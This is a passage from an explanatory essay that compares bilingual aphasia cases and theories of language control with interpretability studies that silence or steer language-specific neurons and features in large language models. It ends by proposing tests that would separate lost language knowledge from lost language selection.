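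These ratios reflect both the effect of the stroke and any earlier difference between the languages. If a woman could name 80 of 100 pictures in her L1 and 64 in her L2, and a stroke halved both figures, she would name 40 and 32. The ratio would remain 1.25, even though the stroke harmed both languages in the same proportion. Among later learners who had reportedly known both languages equally well, the ratio was still 1.09, but such reports are unreliable. *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia* (Russell-Meill, Marte and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of seven questionnaires about language history, in which one participant ranked among the most bilingual on two and among the least bilingual on two others.

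### Destroyed, or out of reach?

In 1895, Pitres proposed that when a bilingual person loses one language after brain damage, the tissue supporting that language survives but the brain inhibits the language, temporarily or permanently. He rejected the explanation that each language has its own tissue, so that a stroke can destroy one language and spare the other. Paradis, in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain*, argues that later cases proved Pitres right, especially those in which the language a patient can use alternates.

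One of these patients was A.D., a 48-year-old nun who was fluent in French and Arabic and injured her head in a moped accident in Morocco. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020) summarise her case in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*. One day she could speak and name pictures only in her first language, and the next day only in her second. Throughout, she understood both languages and could repeat words in both.

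If the accident had destroyed A.D.'s Arabic, she could not have spoken it again a day later. Injured tissue can stop working for a while and then recover, but if each language had its own store, the two stores would have had to fail in turn. Her translations are even harder to explain with separate stores. She could translate into the language that she could not otherwise speak that day, but not into the one that she could. The words of the "missing" language were evidently available for translation but not for other speech.

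David Green attributed this to the different kinds of control that the tasks require. His inhibition account of switch costs starts from the same idea. To name a picture in French, A.D. had to suppress Arabic. To translate an Arabic word into French, she had to suppress the urge to repeat it. If each kind of suppression draws on its own limited resource, one can run out with use while the other is still available. A depleted resource later recovers, which could explain why her abilities alternated.

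Sajid and colleagues, including Green, built a simulation that named pictures, repeated words and translated them. It covered 12 concepts, with a word for each in two languages. When the researchers reduced its confidence in what it perceived but left the words intact, it reproduced A.D.'s pattern. Like Costa's simulation of Chinese readers, it shows that an explanation could account for the observed pattern, but doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

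Paradis's own explanation is that every word has an activation threshold, the amount of stimulation needed to activate it. The threshold falls when a person uses the word, then gradually rises. Brain damage may raise the thresholds of a whole language. Comprehension then survives more easily than speech, because hearing a word provides some of the stimulation, while a speaker has to generate all of it internally. This fits the case of the man who understood "house" but could not say it.

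Paradis treats each language as a subsystem of a larger language system, whereas Green and Abutalebi (2008), in *Understanding the link between bilingual aphasia and language control*, propose a single network for both languages. They also propose a separate control circuit connecting frontal regions with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Damage to this circuit can also cause the opposite of A.D.'s problem, in which one language intrudes on the other. S.J., another patient whom Sajid and colleagues describe, could process sentences normally in Friulian and Italian but kept slipping into Friulian with someone who spoke only Italian.

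E.M.'s stroke mainly affected her left basal ganglia, so her case could also be a failure of control. Aglioti and colleagues instead argue that speaking a first language is a more automatic skill, and that the basal ganglia support automatic skills. According to a related theory, these structures apply grammatical rules, while other regions store words and irregular forms. Green and Abutalebi cite evidence against that theory from two Spanish–Catalan patients who had trouble with grammar. Under the theory, the patients should have found regular verbs harder than irregular ones, but they found regular verbs easier in both languages.

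Alternating recovery therefore shows that a person can become unable to use a language they still know, but not that this happens in every case of selective loss. When the loss is stable, comprehension can help show whether knowledge of the language survives. *Paradoxical recovery in a bilingual patient with aphasia after right capsuloputaminal infarction* (2007) describes a woman who spoke fluent Spanish but could barely speak her native Galician. She still understood both languages, and nothing had changed 16 months later. Her knowledge of Galician had at least partly survived, though she could have lost something needed only for speaking it.

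Brain scans offer some support for the control account. In *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia* (Abutalebi, 2016), three patients recovered both languages similarly and two improved in only one. Language areas had stronger connections with control areas when patients used the better-recovered language. The study had few patients, and it is hard to know whether the stronger connections helped recovery, because using a language more could also strengthen them.

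### One region, two patterns

Researchers have a similar dispute about healthy people's brains. French and English words may activate the same region, but a scan of that region averages the activity of many cells. If three groups of cells had activity of 3, 1 and 2 for French words, and 1, 2 and 3 for English ones, the average would be 2 in both cases even though the patterns differ. Russell-Meill and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which two languages share tissue but produce different patterns of activity within it.

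Surgeons sometimes stimulate points on the brain electrically while a patient names pictures, to find out which tissue to avoid removing. According to Russell-Meill and colleagues, the same points typically support both languages. Green and Abutalebi discuss studies that also found points where stimulation disrupted naming in only one language. They argue that this is compatible with a shared network, because the parts needed for a given word may be spread over a region. How much the two languages' networks overlap also seems to depend on proficiency. *Language Brain Representation in Bilinguals With Different Age of Appropriation and Proficiency* cites a meta-analysis in which the networks were more alike in highly proficient people.

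Researchers need to compare words to show that two languages share meanings, because overlap between the languages is not enough by itself. Green and Abutalebi describe a scanning experiment by Crinion and colleagues that used priming with German–English and Japanese–English bilinguals. It identified the front of the temporal lobe as a common site for word meaning, while the head of the caudate, part of the basal ganglia, responded to a change of language. The experiment separated a region for meaning from one involved in control, as Green's account requires. Decoding would be a stricter test of shared meaning. A program learns to distinguish the patterns of brain activity for "horse" and "duck" in English, then tries to identify the same animals from the patterns for the German words.

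### Neurons that fire mainly for French

In a language model, researchers can measure the individual units. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, studied the neurons in the feed-forward networks of Llama 2 and other models. Each neuron computes a number for every token, and they counted it as active when the number was above zero. They gave the models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded p, the share of tokens for which a neuron was active. They then divided each neuron's shares by their total, to get p′, and calculated the entropy:

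LAPE = −Σ p′ log₂ p′

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. If a neuron is active for 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages, its entropy is about 1.1 bits. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of 2.8 bits. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language.

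The largest Llama 2 model has 2.29 million neurons, and about 23,000 of them qualified as language-specific. French had 6,082 and English only 836. Most were near the beginning or end of the model. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

To silence these neurons, the researchers set their values to zero. They then had GPT-4 score the model's answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10:

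| Neurons silenced | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random ones | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

A small set of neurons clearly matters a lot, but labeling one of these sets "French" is imprecise, because silencing the Spanish neurons harmed the French answers almost as much as silencing the French ones did.

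Later papers point out weaknesses in the selection method. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes that the result depends on which languages researchers include. A neuron that is active for both French and Catalan looks specific to French if researchers don't test Catalan. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) adds that a neuron can count as language-specific even if several languages share it. The choice of text could also mislead researchers. French Wikipedia probably has more articles about French towns than the other editions do, so a neuron for such towns might look like a neuron for French. Translations of the same articles would remove this difference.

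### Did the model lose French?

Tang and colleagues conclude that silencing these neurons damages both understanding and writing, but their main tests can't separate the two. Those tests measured the quality of written answers and perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. As with switch costs, surprisal could rise just because the model is less likely to choose French, even if it chooses among French words as well as before.

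Two of their examples look more like a failure of selection. In one, the researchers silenced the model's Chinese neurons and asked it, in simplified Chinese characters, about standing on the summit of Everest. It answered sensibly, but in a mixture of traditional characters and English. It had apparently understood the question, much as the man in Louisiana understood "house". In the other, they silenced the Spanish neurons, activated the Chinese ones and asked in Spanish how to manage time better. The model gave relevant advice in Chinese. These are single examples, and the neurons silenced in the first may have been tied to a script rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues for the importance of script.

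Tang and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention on the undamaged model, which often replied in the wrong language. They raised the activity of the neurons for the question's language to its usual level for that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 73% to 90% for French and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The quality of the answers improved slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese. Llama 2 could evidently already write Indonesian but often failed to select it.

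### Changing the output language through a few features

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, provide more direct evidence for a separate means of selection. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward networks using a limited number of active features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

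output at layer k ≈ constant + contributions from active features in layers 1 to k

This lets researchers trace how features influence one another and, eventually, the predicted word. Harrasse and colleagues again used entropy to measure how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers tended to be specific to one language, while features in the middle layers responded to several. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages, so English is not required for the middle layers to develop shared features.

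In the models' late layers, the researchers found a few features that were active for 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. They set the original language's features to zero and added another language's features, using the values from a translation of the same prompt. The right word in the new language then ranked considerably higher among the models' predictions. To make it the top prediction, the researchers usually had to change more features or try different strengths.

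The features therefore help select a language, but they may not do so alone. The intervention may also be flawed, because values copied from a translated prompt could carry information about the answer as well as the language. Taking them from an unrelated text in the new language would avoid this. Most of the models had only 68 or 177 million parameters, although Llama 3.2, with a billion, also had a shared middle.

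Some knowledge may still be tied to a language. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) describes research suggesting that models reason with similar neurons in different languages but store facts in a more language-specific way. So a model could keep its French vocabulary in a shared form but lose facts it had learned only from French text.

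### Tests for a silenced model

The two explanations predict different results once researchers have silenced a model's French neurons:

| Test | If French is gone | If only its selection is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a French text in English | fails | succeeds |
| Translate from French into English | fails | succeeds |
| Choose between "fleur" and "voiture" in a French sentence | guesses | chooses correctly |
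| Receive a signal to write French from another source | French stays poor | French returns |

A test of French comprehension needs a control, because an English speaker who knows no French can understand much of a sentence about a restaurant menu. Researchers could avoid words that resemble English ones, or give the same questions to a model that has never learned French. A model that understands French well could still have lost part of it, since understanding a word is usually easier than producing it. Testing translation in both directions would help detect such a loss. A.D.'s case is a reason to test translation and ordinary writing separately, as one may survive without the other.

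To test whether the silenced neurons stored French or helped to select it, researchers could leave them off and begin the model's answer with a few French words, or add a steering vector averaged over many unrelated French texts. If the model then wrote good French about the right subject, the neurons had probably helped to select French rather than store it. Switching the neurons back on would not distinguish between the two, because it would undo the damage in either case.

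Tang and colleagues silenced early and late neurons together, but another test could silence them separately. The early neurons may help a model read French, and the late ones may help it write French. Harrasse and colleagues found that early layers had to reassemble Arabic words that the tokenizer had split. If the two groups do have these separate roles, silencing only the early French neurons should impair comprehension, while silencing only the late ones should spare it. The control account would need revision if silencing either group impaired comprehension equally.

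Hospitals could not run such a series of tests on patients, because a stroke damages whatever tissue an artery supplies, and doctors seldom know how well the patient spoke each language beforehand. In a model, researchers can test French, silence exactly 6,082 neurons, test again, restore them and repeat the experiment with 6,082 others. They can also silence half of a set, or replace the neurons' values with averages instead of zeros, since zeros may create hidden states that never occur in normal use. Electrical stimulation during surgery is the closest human equivalent because its effects are also temporary, but surgeons can stimulate only a few points, and only in patients who need an operation.
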